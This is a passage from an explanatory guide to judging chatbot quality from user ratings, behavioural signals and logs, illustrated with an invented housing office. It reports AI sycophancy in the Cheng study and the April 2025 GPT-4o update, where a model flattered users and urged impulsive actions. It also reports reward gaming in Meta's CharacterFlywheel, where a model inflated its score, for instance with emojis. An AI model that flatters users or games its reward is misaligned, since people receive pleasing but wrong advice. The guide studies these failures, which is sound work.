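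People have more reason to be cautious about medical advice, yet they accept much of it too. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them as well. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions with answers by doctors or by the model, without knowing which was which.

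| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The less accurate AI answers scored at least as well as the doctors' on all three measures, though the differences were not statistically significant. If the invented assistant's tenants accepted 95% of its correct answers and 87% of its wrong ones, about a fifth of the accepted answers would be wrong, barely less than the 22% among all answers. The invented table assumes tenants are better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, since they are satisfied with 90% of correct answers but only 45% of wrong ones.

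However, "less accurate" did not always mean false. An answer fell into that group even if three physicians answered "maybe" and one answered "yes". The physicians also knew that a machine had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues had other physicians assess answers from AI and doctors without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some answers in the less accurate group may therefore have been more accurate than their label suggested. Another limitation is that the participants only imagined being the patient.

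Programmers can often test an answer by running its code, but in an early study even they missed mistakes. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its 12 participants overlooked incorrect information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of those answers were wrong.

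All three studies used models that are now several generations old. Current models make fewer mistakes, so a smaller share of satisfied users will have received a wrong answer. But people using a better model don't know any more about the subject themselves, and the remaining errors may be harder for them to notice.

### Length, confidence and fluency

People who can't check the content of an answer may rely on its style. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues prepared each explanation in nine versions, combining three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest versions gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. Each of the 179 participants saw only one version for any given question.

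Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Stated confidence also strongly affected whether participants believed an answer. They believed "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. Such wording can help users if it matches the model's internal confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which it did, participants judged the answers considerably more accurately. They did not choose better answers themselves, however, because knowing that an answer is doubtful isn't enough to find the right one. A housing chatbot that is unsure of a deadline should therefore say so and tell the tenant whom to ask.

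The experiment measured belief rather than satisfaction. But if people give higher ratings to answers they believe, an office that compares two versions of its chatbot by counting thumbs-up ratings may reject the version that expresses uncertainty.

The evidence on fluency is less direct. Shekar and colleagues' participants rated the AI answers easier to understand than the doctors', at about 4.5 out of 5 against 4.0, and *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* attributes the overlooked errors partly to ChatGPT's articulate style. But neither study isolated the effect of fluency, which would require showing people the same facts in both clear and clumsy prose.

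### Agreement and welcome news

A reply can also please users by telling them they are right. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for excessive agreement or flattery by an AI model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested its effects on 2,405 people.

Two of their three experiments used written scenarios based on posts to a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had sided with the writer. Participants imagined being the writer and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be either approving or disapproving.

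In all three experiments, people who received approval became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. According to an earlier version of the article, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), average quality ratings were 9% higher for the flattering model in both the live experiment and one of the scenario experiments, and people's stated likelihood of returning to it was 13% higher.

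Participants didn't seem to recognise the flattery. They called the flattering model "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants used such words for the disapproving one. Neither telling people that a reply came from a machine rather than a person nor making its tone warmer significantly changed its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Friendly wording did affect how much people trusted the model's morals, but it was the model's approval that changed their judgment of the quarrel.

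The disapproving chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the results show that people prefer approval to condemnation. They may not prefer it as strongly to a balanced reply. No one could say who was right in those 800 quarrels, either. The scenario experiments come closer to testing wrong answers because the forum had reached a verdict, but a popular verdict on someone's behavior is not a fact that a grader can look up.

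A housing chatbot's answers are often good or bad news for the tenant. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged algorithms to be fairer and more trustworthy when the outcome favoured them. The same tendency would distort ratings of answers about rules. Suppose a tenant asks whether she can appeal after the deadline. She hopes to be told "We usually accept late appeals", and she has no reason to doubt that reply. If the true answer is no, a correct reply will probably get a lower rating than the false one. An office can check for this in its own log by marking each graded answer as good or bad news for the tenant, then comparing the ratings of correct answers in the two groups.

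### Rating before acting

Most people who rate a reply do so before acting on it. For example, a tenant who is given the wrong appeal deadline learns of the mistake only when the office rejects her appeal.

Anthropic's records of rated conversations with Claude offer some evidence of how people's opinions differ before and after they face the consequences. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by leading them to false beliefs about reality, making moral judgments for them, or steering them into actions that don't reflect their values. In a typical case, a user asks what to text a former partner and sends the model's words unchanged. Software classified 1.5 million conversations in the main study, and Anthropic estimates that roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations were severe cases, depending on the subject.

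Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each kind of conversation, they compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for the whole set.

| Kind of conversation | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Could distort the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions | Above average for all three |
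| User appears to have adopted a false belief | Above average |
| User appears to have adopted a moral judgment that was not their own | Well below average |
| User appears to have acted against their own values | Well below average |

The second row most closely matches the situation of a misinformed tenant. People who had come to believe something false tended to approve of the conversation that led them to it, presumably because they didn't know it was false. In the last row, users had often sent a message the model had drafted and come back to say they regretted it, and a common reaction was "it wasn't me".

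The contrast between those two rows is consistent with the idea that consequences change ratings, but it can't prove it. The classifier recognised harmful actions partly by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret will naturally give fewer thumbs-up. That row also leaves out users who regretted an action but never told Claude. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and they apply to whole conversations, so a thumbs-up may have been for something other than the passage that caused concern. Sharma and colleagues point out that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. They found the same pattern in every subject area, however, so it is unlikely that a few popular subjects produced it.

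Many of these conversations were about relationships, health or spiritual beliefs, and they could run to dozens of messages. Questions about rent are much less intimate, but they raise a similar timing problem. A later survey can reduce this problem by asking about the result, such as whether the office accepted the appeal.

### When ratings become a target

A rating that is only a rough guide to quality becomes less reliable when people use it to decide what the chatbot should do. Suppose 12 of every 100 answers from the invented housing office's chatbot are wrong and leave tenants dissatisfied. The office wants to raise satisfaction and compares two changes. The first corrects six of those 12 answers. The second corrects none of the chatbot's errors but makes it sound warmer and more certain, so that six of the 12 wrong answers now please tenants.

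| | Before | Six errors corrected | Six errors made more pleasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied tenants | 80 | 86 | 86 |
| Correct answers | 78 | 84 | 78 |
| Satisfied tenants with a wrong answer | 10 (12.5%) | 10 (11.6%) | 16 (18.6%) |

An office can't tell from the ratings which of the two changes was made. The second takes much less work, because rewriting the chatbot's instructions takes an afternoon, while correcting answers requires someone who knows the rules. An office that repeatedly keeps whichever version scores best will therefore tend to accumulate the second kind of change, even if nobody intends to mislead tenants.

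#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a mistake of this sort with ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

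Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Those who had the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

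By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and will block releases based on testers' concerns, even when the ratings are good.

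The incident doesn't show how much of the damage came from the ratings, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. The failed pre-release test is a clearer lesson for an organisation with a small chatbot. Users who tried the new version gave their honest opinion of it, and OpenAI treated that opinion as evidence of something the users hadn't judged.

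#### Predicting users' reactions at Meta

Meta's engineers met related problems when they trained software to predict whether users would like a reply. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These are social chatbots, which Meta designs to be engaging company rather than to give correct information. The team trained separate models to predict several reactions, including a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and whether the user would carry on talking. It found four biases in them:

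- **Delayed feedback.** Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer. The model therefore learned to prefer wordy answers to clarifying questions.
- **Ending bias.** Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so the model learned to favour flattery.
- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive and negative reactions differed greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and making images. The model could predict reactions by recognising the activity, without assessing the reply.
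- **Confounding context.** The model paid too much attention to the user's mood in earlier messages and too little to the latest reply.

Each of these could mislead even a housing office that only reads its ratings and never trains a model. If tenants seldom give clarifying questions a good rating, an assistant that asks "Is your tenancy joint or in your name only?" may look worse than one that guesses. If answers about repairs get mostly thumbs-down, a good answer about a broken boiler may score below a poor one about opening hours. A tenant who is furious about the boiler may also give the next answer a low rating, however good it is.

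Because of these biases, Nie and colleagues did not train the chatbot directly to maximise predicted reactions. They used predictions of a thumbs-up and continued conversation only as additional scores when choosing training examples. Their main scoring model learned from trained annotators' comparisons of pairs of replies.

Even that scoring model became unreliable when the team optimized the chatbot too far against it. On users' conversations, it rated the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, while successful versions usually won between 50% and 65% of such comparisons. On internal test conversations, the twelfth version won only 43.7%. In a week-long trial with real users, it barely changed how many people engaged with the characters, and those who did engaged 2.9% less. The version had learned habits that raised its score, such as using far more emojis.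 The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and compares results on the two sets of conversations before each release.

Meta measured success by engagement, which is no better a measure of correctness than a thumbs-up. But the same precaution applies to any score. If ratings rise sharply after a change while the officers' grades stay flat, the office should suspect that the change made the answers more pleasing rather than better.

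Scores that reflect more than users' immediate reactions may be safer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model to select the best. Users' thumbs ratings had suggested a strong preference for disempowering replies, but selecting replies with this model made them neither much more nor much less common.

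### What users know and graders do not

Users are poor judges of whether a reply states a rule correctly, but often only they can tell whether it helped them. An officer grading the reply "Fill in the transfer form on our website" can confirm that this is the correct form, but the tenant knows that it won't open on her phone. She also knows facts that she didn't type. A reply about ending a tenancy may be correct for most tenants but useless to her because she shares hers with a brother who has moved abroad. An officer who sees only her question will mark that reply correct.

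The eight dissatisfied tenants in 100 who received a correct answer therefore aren't necessarily mistaken. Some dislike the rule, but others may have found the reply confusing or unsuited to their situation. Expert answers can be hard to understand. In Shekar and colleagues' study, the public found the doctors' replies the hardest to follow.

The experiments also give some evidence that users can judge whether an answer is correct. Steyvers and colleagues' participants did slightly better than chance, and when the model expressed doubt, they interpreted it sensibly. The programmers in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons, and ten of the 12 named correctness as the main reason for their preferences. Even after withdrawing its update, OpenAI still held that a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In the invented case, something did go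 wrong in at least 12 of 20 complaints, and in more if some of the other eight were about a broken link or a confusing sentence.

How far the office can rely on a rating depends on what it asked and when. Even if the people who reply are typical of all users, they can answer only some of its questions:

| What the office wants to know | Can a rating settle it? |
|---|---|
| Was the reply too long, too slow or rude? | Yes, because the user's opinion is the fact in question |
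| Does the user expect to use the chatbot again? | Yes, as a statement of intention |
| Did the link or form work? | Yes, if the user has tried it |
| Did the user understand the reply? | Partly, because people can misunderstand without noticing |
| Did the reply fit the user's circumstances? | Partly, because the user knows the circumstances but perhaps not which of them matter |
| Did the advice solve the problem? | Only after the user has acted on it and seen the result |
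| Is the deadline correct? | No, someone has to check the rule |
| Did the reply leave out something important? | No, because the user doesn't know what is missing |

A thumbs-down alone doesn't show which of these reasons the tenant had. The office can find out by offering a few options after the click, such as "I didn't understand it", "It doesn't fit my situation", "The link doesn't work" and "I don't like the rule". It can act on the first three without having an expert check whether the tenant is right. If it also offers "I think this is wrong", an officer has to check the answer against the rules before anyone changes it, because some of those tenants will be objecting to a correct answer.

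## Inferring satisfaction from what users do and write

Tenants rated only 306 of the invented housing assistant's 8,500 answers, but they did something after every one, even if they only closed the window. Some rephrased the question, argued, said thanks or rang the office. Analysts use these actions, called behavioural signals or implicit feedback, to infer how satisfied people were. The signals cover users who never rate an answer, but few of those users meant to express an opinion, so the analyst has to guess what each action meant.

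### Two readings of each signal

Any of the common signals can follow a good answer or a bad one:

| What the user does | Favourable reading | Unfavourable reading | What helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the question | The first answer helped her ask something more exact | The first answer missed the point | Comparing the two questions |
| Corrects the chatbot | She is adding a detail she had left out | The answer was wrong | Checking the rule, since she may be mistaken |
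| Says thanks | The answer solved her problem | She is being polite, or believes a false answer | Grading the answer |
| Opens a source | She wants the form or the full details | She doubts the answer or can't follow it | Her next message, if any |
| Asks for a person | Her case needs an officer | She has given up on the chatbot | The messages before the request |
| Leaves | She has what she needs | She has given up | A later survey |
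| Returns | She trusts the chatbot with a new question | The old problem is still there | Comparing the subjects |
| Phones afterwards | She is acting on the advice, for example by booking a repair | The chatbot didn't help | The officer's notes of the call |

The surrounding messages often show whether a rephrased question or a request for a person is a sign of dissatisfaction. If a tenant asks "How do I appeal?" and then "How do I appeal a refused transfer?", the first reply may have shown her that there are several kinds of appeal. If she asks for the same thing three times in different words, the assistant has probably misunderstood her. Asking for a person after three useless replies is a complaint, but a tenant who smells gas should ask for one however good the chatbot is.

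The office can measure how informative a signal is by comparing it with the officers' grades. Suppose tenants rephrased their question after 42 of the 400 graded answers, and 26 of those 42 were among the 88 answers the officers had not marked correct. That is 62%, compared with 22% of the whole sample, so an officer who reads the answers before a rephrased question will find bad ones almost three times as fast as one who reads at random. But tenants didn't rephrase after the other 62 bad answers. An office that counted every answer without a rephrased question as a success would estimate accuracy at about 90%, instead of the 78% the officers found.

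### When silence means success

No user message follows the last answer in a conversation to help interpret it. Web search researchers faced this problem long before chatbots became common. They used to treat an abandoned search, in which the user clicked on nothing and didn't search again, as a failure.

Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, argued that users who abandon a search may already have what they need. They called an abandonment good if the results page itself met the user's need, as when someone looks up tomorrow's weather and reads the forecast at the top. They sampled searches from a week of Google's logs in autumn 2008, choosing those after which the user did nothing more for 24 hours. The share that an ideal results page could have answered ranged from 19% on computers in Japan to 55% on phones in the United States.

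Those figures are upper limits, because the researchers judged the wording of each search and could not ask the people who typed it. They then looked at the pages that Google returned, which clearly or possibly answered 70% of the answerable searches on phones and 56% of those on computers. Good abandonment is probably more common with a chatbot, which is designed to answer on the spot, but the percentages for web search can't be applied to chatbots.

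It is hard to tell good abandonment from bad using records alone. For *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues asked 60 people to look up simple facts on a phone and say how satisfied they were. Time spent on the results page had no significant relationship with satisfaction, and people who swiped more were only very slightly less satisfied. By combining many such measurements, the researchers' software told good abandonment from bad with 75% accuracy.

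People did little better when they had to guess whether a user was satisfied. Williams and colleagues also showed judges real abandoned searches, along with the results page and the user's previous and next searches. The first two judges agreed on whether the user had been satisfied 73% of the time (kappa 0.46). A housing office that reports short conversations as successes, or long ones as signs of interest, is also guessing, with less information than those judges had.

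### Why a contained conversation may not be a resolved one

The containment rate is the share of conversations in which the user never reached a human employee. Managers like to report it because each contained conversation looks like a phone call avoided.

Suppose the housing assistant's 10,000 questions came in 5,000 conversations, and 500 of those ended with a transfer to an officer. The containment rate is 90%. The office matches the other 4,500 conversations with its telephone records and finds that in 700 cases the tenant rang about the same subject within a week. That leaves 3,800 conversations, or 76% of the total, with no further contact. Some of these tenants got what they needed, but others gave up, asked a neighbour, or believed a wrong deadline and haven't found out yet.

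The office could push containment close to 100% by removing the option to speak to an officer, but that wouldn't help users solve their problems. The rate also counts every transfer as a failure, even a necessary one like the transfer for the gas leak. *Investigating the user experience of customer service chatbot interaction* (2021) suggests asking instead whether the replies were relevant and whether they brought the user closer to solving the problem.

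A survey of Telenor's customers shows how far apart a relevant topic and a solved problem can be. Kvale, Freddi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the User Experience of Customer Service Chatbots*, analysed 5,687 replies from people who had used the telecoms company's intent-based chatbot in Norway between February and May 2020. The survey asked how satisfied they were and whether the chatbot had solved their problem. These are some of the most frequent topics:

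| Topic that the chatbot recognised | Problem fully solved | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten PIN code | 65% | 70% |
| Activating a SIM card | 49% | 53% |
| Cancelling a subscription | 44% | 56% |
| Question about an invoice | 5% | 11% |
| Help with a router | 3% | 13% |
| Help with email | 0% | 10% |

In all these conversations, the chatbot matched the message to a topic and replied, so a count of answered questions would include both the email and the PIN code cases. The successful topics were narrow, and the chatbot could often complete the task itself. On the unsuccessful topics, it gave general advice covering many different faults.

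Across all topics, 97% of customers whose problem was fully solved were satisfied, compared with 55% of those with a partly solved problem and 4% of those with an unsolved one. The link may be weaker than it looks, because people answered both questions in the same survey and an annoyed customer may have marked everything down. Only 18% of those invited replied, and all of them had logged in.

### How well logs predict ratings

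If users' behaviour closely reflected their satisfaction, software could use it to predict how users who left no rating would have rated the chatbot. Ay, Freddi and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Conversation logs as a source of insight* by comparing the logs of a heavily used intent-based customer-service chatbot with its users' satisfaction scores.

A model that used only general features of a conversation, such as the number of messages and the number of topics recognised, explained 10% of the variation in satisfaction. On this scale, 0% is no better than predicting the average score for everybody, and 100% is a perfect prediction. Adding the type of topic raised the figure to 27%. Accuracy varied widely between areas of support, and the researchers concluded that each area may need its own model.

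Even 27% leaves most of the differences between users unexplained. The typical error shrinks by the square root of the unexplained share:

- With 10% explained, the error is √0.90 = 0.95 of what it was, a reduction of 5%.
- With 27% explained, the error is √0.73 = 0.85 of what it was, a reduction of 15%.

If predicting the average for everyone typically missed a user's score by 1.5 points out of five, the better model would still miss by about 1.3. It couldn't reliably pick out the unhappy users. Much of its advantage came from using the conversation's subject, so it would probably give a good answer about routers a low score because most router conversations go badly. Such a model is trained only on conversations that users scored, so it is open to the same selection bias as the ratings.

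In *Mining the Minds of Customers from Online Chat Logs* (2015), which covers more than 170,000 chats between customers and human staff, the mood people expressed predicted their satisfaction better than the chat's length, its time of day or the speed of replies. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) used language models to look for patterns of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in what people write, including messages to a customer-service chatbot. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Cognitive and Emotional Dynamics for AI-Based Conversational Satisfaction Prediction*, improved predictions by also modelling users' emotions and likely reasons for dissatisfaction.

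Other researchers have used logs to find troubled conversations without predicting a score. In *Towards Designing a Conversation Mining System for Customer Service Chatbots* (December 2022), Schloß, Gnewuch and Maedche described a system they had designed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They drew on 91,678 conversations with 40 intent-based chatbots in the energy industry, and on interviews with six people who built or ran such chatbots. The conversations averaged only 3.2 messages.

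Their system looks for warning signs at several stages. A user's message may be very long, very short or misspelt. The software may have assigned low confidence to the topic it chose, or rated several topics almost equally. Later, the user may repeat a message, see the same form again, abandon a procedure halfway, ask for a person or express anger.

Schloß and colleagues left out four things that software of the time couldn't easily measure: whether the chatbot had picked the wrong topic, whether the question was out of scope, and whether the reply was relevant and understandable. These are what an office most needs to know. The system also couldn't recognise a returning customer, because the logs had no code linking one person's conversations. The 2022 paper didn't compare the warning signs with ratings. The follow-up, *Designing a Conversation Mining System for Customer Service Chatbots*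 (Schloß, Espitia and Gnewuch, 2023), reported that four focus groups had found the system helpful for deciding where to start improving a chatbot. That use is reasonable, since a warning sign can be worth investigating even if it is often a false alarm.

### Judging by goal instead of by message

A count of good and bad answers can misrepresent what happened to the user. Suppose a tenant asks the housing assistant when her rent is due and gets the right date. She then asks how to add her partner to the tenancy and gets a page about pests. She rephrases and gets the correct page. Two of the three answers were right, but that count doesn't show that she got both things she wanted and had to ask twice for one of them.

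Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Goal*, proposed judging each of those wants separately. They work at Amazon, and in October 2025 they described how they evaluated AIDA, an assistant that answers employees' questions about matters such as expenses and computer problems, and can also apply for leave on their behalf. Their method has three steps:

1. Split the conversation into goals. A new goal starts when the user asks for something different, as opposed to following up on the last request.
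2. Mark the goal as successful only if every reply in it was correct and helpful.
3. Give each failed goal a code for its cause, based on the first reply that went wrong.

By this rule, the tenant's conversation has one success and one failure, even though she got the page in the end. Piskala and colleagues chose a strict rule because they want the assistant to be right first time. If an office counted only the last reply in each goal, both goals would be successes. Either rule is acceptable, but readers need to know which one was used to interpret a reported success rate.

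Three language models label every conversation and the majority decides. If all three disagree, a human expert does. In a sample of 1,915 goals, 1,488 were successful, or 78%. The other 427 had these causes:

| Cause of failure | Meaning | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | The search found nothing relevant when it should have | 164 |
| Language understanding | The assistant misunderstood the request | 116 |
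| Incorrect retrieval | The search found the wrong documents | 70 |
| System error | The reply timed out or broke off | 43 |
| Refusal | The assistant refused a legitimate question | 17 |
| Incorrect routing | The question went to the wrong part of the assistant | 17, with the next row |
| Unsupported question | The assistant was not designed for the request | (included above) |

The instructions to the language models, printed in an appendix, number the codes differently from the main text, so anyone copying the method would need to check them. Code E4 means a retrieval failure in one list and a misunderstanding in the other, and those are the two largest groups. The last cause also conflicts with the idea that some questions are rightly declined, since a goal can count as failed when the assistant declines a request outside its scope.

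Success was lower, at 66%, for goals that took two or more messages. Piskala and colleagues attribute this to complexity, but the strict rule alone would lower success on longer goals. If a chatbot got 85% of its replies right regardless of difficulty, it would succeed in 72% of two-message goals (0.85 × 0.85) and 61% of three-message goals. Failures also make goals longer, because people who get a bad answer ask again.

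In the results section, the success rate rose from 64% in February 2025 to 78% in April. In the abstract, it rose from 63% to 79% over six months. Human reviewers fully agreed with the models' labels in about 75% of cases. They disagreed most often about the cause of a failure.

The models rate a reply partly by how the user responds, so they may fail to detect a fluent false answer. The method's developers acknowledge this limitation, which is the most serious one for a question-answering service.

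### Finding the feedback that users type

Some users say what they think of a chatbot in the chat itself, but its developers may have no way to find these comments. AISafety.info's *AI Safety Chatbot* announced a prototype that used AI safety research to answer questions, and said the team planned to add thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In the 2023 discussion of the post, a reader suggested that people could just tell the chatbot what they thought, since the team had logs. Another doubted that anyone could find such comments by searching for the word "feedback". A team member replied that they logged everything but had no process for automatically finding messages meant as feedback.

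Someone who is unhappy with an answer is more likely to write "no, the other form" than "here is my feedback". A language model can look for such messages if it sees each one with the reply before it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used five categories, shown here with invented messages to the housing assistant:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "I mean the deadline for appealing, not for applying" |
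| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, my letter says 21 days" |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong" |
| Asking for clarification | "You haven't said where I send it" |
| Praise | "Perfect, thank you" |

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. More than half of these later messages were feedback, and most of that feedback was negative. These figures probably overstate how common feedback is elsewhere, because about two-thirds of the conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback, and because the definition is broad enough to include a request to label the axis of a chart.

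Two of the researchers agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.70. GPT-4o-mini did much worse. With the better of two sets of instructions, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it picked out actually did. Newer models will probably do better, but a team should still test them on hand-labelled messages, as it should for any other label.

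Praise needs particularly careful interpretation. Liu and colleagues read examples and found that people tended to praise the model for answering requests it should have refused. A tenant might likewise thank the housing assistant for predicting that she will win her appeal, even though it is meant to decline such questions.

### The dispute over what typed feedback is worth

Researchers disagree about whether users' typed complaints can improve a chatbot's answers. Liu and colleagues took conversations in which a user had been dissatisfied with a reply and had GPT-4o-mini write two new replies, one from the original question alone and one that also drew on the first reply and the user's complaint. They then compared the two using a reward model, software trained to score replies. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, the reward model scored the reply based on the complaint higher only 48% of the time, even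 when its input included the complaint.

Liu and colleagues also used the new replies to train two small language models. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions, including the complaints gave better results in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions, including them gave worse results in all four. In the most extreme case, the score was 32 with the complaints and 52 without. They concluded that such feedback is informative about users but noisy as training data.

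In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the evaluation was at fault. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly on programming and mathematics, and planted errors in them, such as a reversed condition or a missing step. This gave 2,000 answers with a known error. They also collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations, leaving out those that reflected one person's wishes, such as when a user gets a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

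Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised each answer with and without the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had dealt with it. In a separate test, the same stronger model acted as an LLM judge and chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column covers only the cases in which the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault and the other had not:

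| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every row, but the judge often missed the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a judge misses faults that a similar model can't find without help, and that it favors improvements in style. In a further test on planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions. It chose the corrected answer 88% of the time when it had fixed the same error without help, but 72% of the time when it had needed feedback.

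The results for planted errors are more convincing than those for real conversations, because human annotators and the automatic checker agreed more closely on whether a revision had fixed the fault. The kappa was 0.81 on 94 examples with planted errors, but only 0.24 on 63 examples from real conversations. The checker decided which revisions counted as fixed, so both the rise from 70% to 89% and the judge's apparent failures depend on it. Some of the revisions that the judge appeared to misjudge may not have fixed the fault.

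The checker also compared each revision with the complaint, which favours revisions that do what the user asked. This is harmless for the planted errors, because the simulated user was always right, but real users can be wrong. If a tenant insists that she has 28 days to appeal because a neighbour told her so, a revision that changes the correct 21 days to 28 resolves her complaint but makes the answer false.

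The new results also don't overturn the earlier ones on training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they didn't train any models. GPT-4 graded both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, and the complaints seemed to help on the easier one. That pattern could arise because GPT-4 missed difficult corrections or because feedback is less useful for difficult questions.

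If a housing office uses typed complaints only to find faults, it doesn't need to wait for researchers to settle the dispute, because an officer checks the rule before anyone changes an answer.

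## Deciding what to fix and testing whether it worked

The invented housing office now has several lists of faults, drawn from graded answers, declined questions, ratings and complaints typed into the chat. It can't fix everything at once, so it has to choose what to work on. A change that corrects one answer may make another worse, so it also has to test whether each change helped.

### Ranking problems by the harm they do

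A simple score for each subject multiplies three numbers: how many answers the chatbot gives on it each month, the share that are wrong, and the harm one wrong answer does. The first number comes from the log and the second from graded answers, but staff have to agree on the third. Suppose the housing officers assign 2 points to a wrong answer about repairs, because it usually delays a repair. They assign 3 points to a wrong answer about rent, which may lead to a late fee, and 10 to one about transfers, which could make a tenant lose the right to appeal.

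| | Repairs | Rent | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the month | 2,000 | 1,500 | 600 |
| Share wrong | 25% | 15% | 40% |
| Wrong answers | 500 | 225 | 240 |
| Harm per wrong answer | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total harm** | **1,000** | **675** | **2,400** |
| Thumbs-down received | 128 | 18 | 9 |

Transfers draw the fewest complaints, even though wrong answers about them do the most harm. A tenant can see that her boiler is still broken, but a tenant who was given the wrong appeal deadline doesn't know it's wrong yet.

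The points for harm are judgements, but the office may not need exact values. Transfers rank above repairs as long as a wrong answer about transfers does more than about twice the harm of one about repairs. The failure rates are uncertain too. Only about 28 of the month's 400 graded answers would concern transfers, and if 11 of them were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be 24% to 58%. Even at 24%, transfers would score about 1,400, more than the 1,000 for repairs.

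The office can score questions the chatbot wrongly declined to answer in the same way, usually with fewer points, since a tenant who gets no answer at least knows to ask elsewhere. The office should also consider how much work each repair takes. If correcting one sentence on a web page would remove most of the errors about rent, the office should do that today.

Rankings based on feedback alone leave out most of this information. The State of Indiana's *Ask Indiana feedback analysis* sorts comments about the state's chatbot by subject and gives each subject a general sentiment, such as "Mostly Negative" for benefits and social services. Its table doesn't give the number of questions, the failure rate or the harm for each subject. It also includes a category for testing by staff and other states, where the sentiment was positive.

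### Turning failures into a fixed test set

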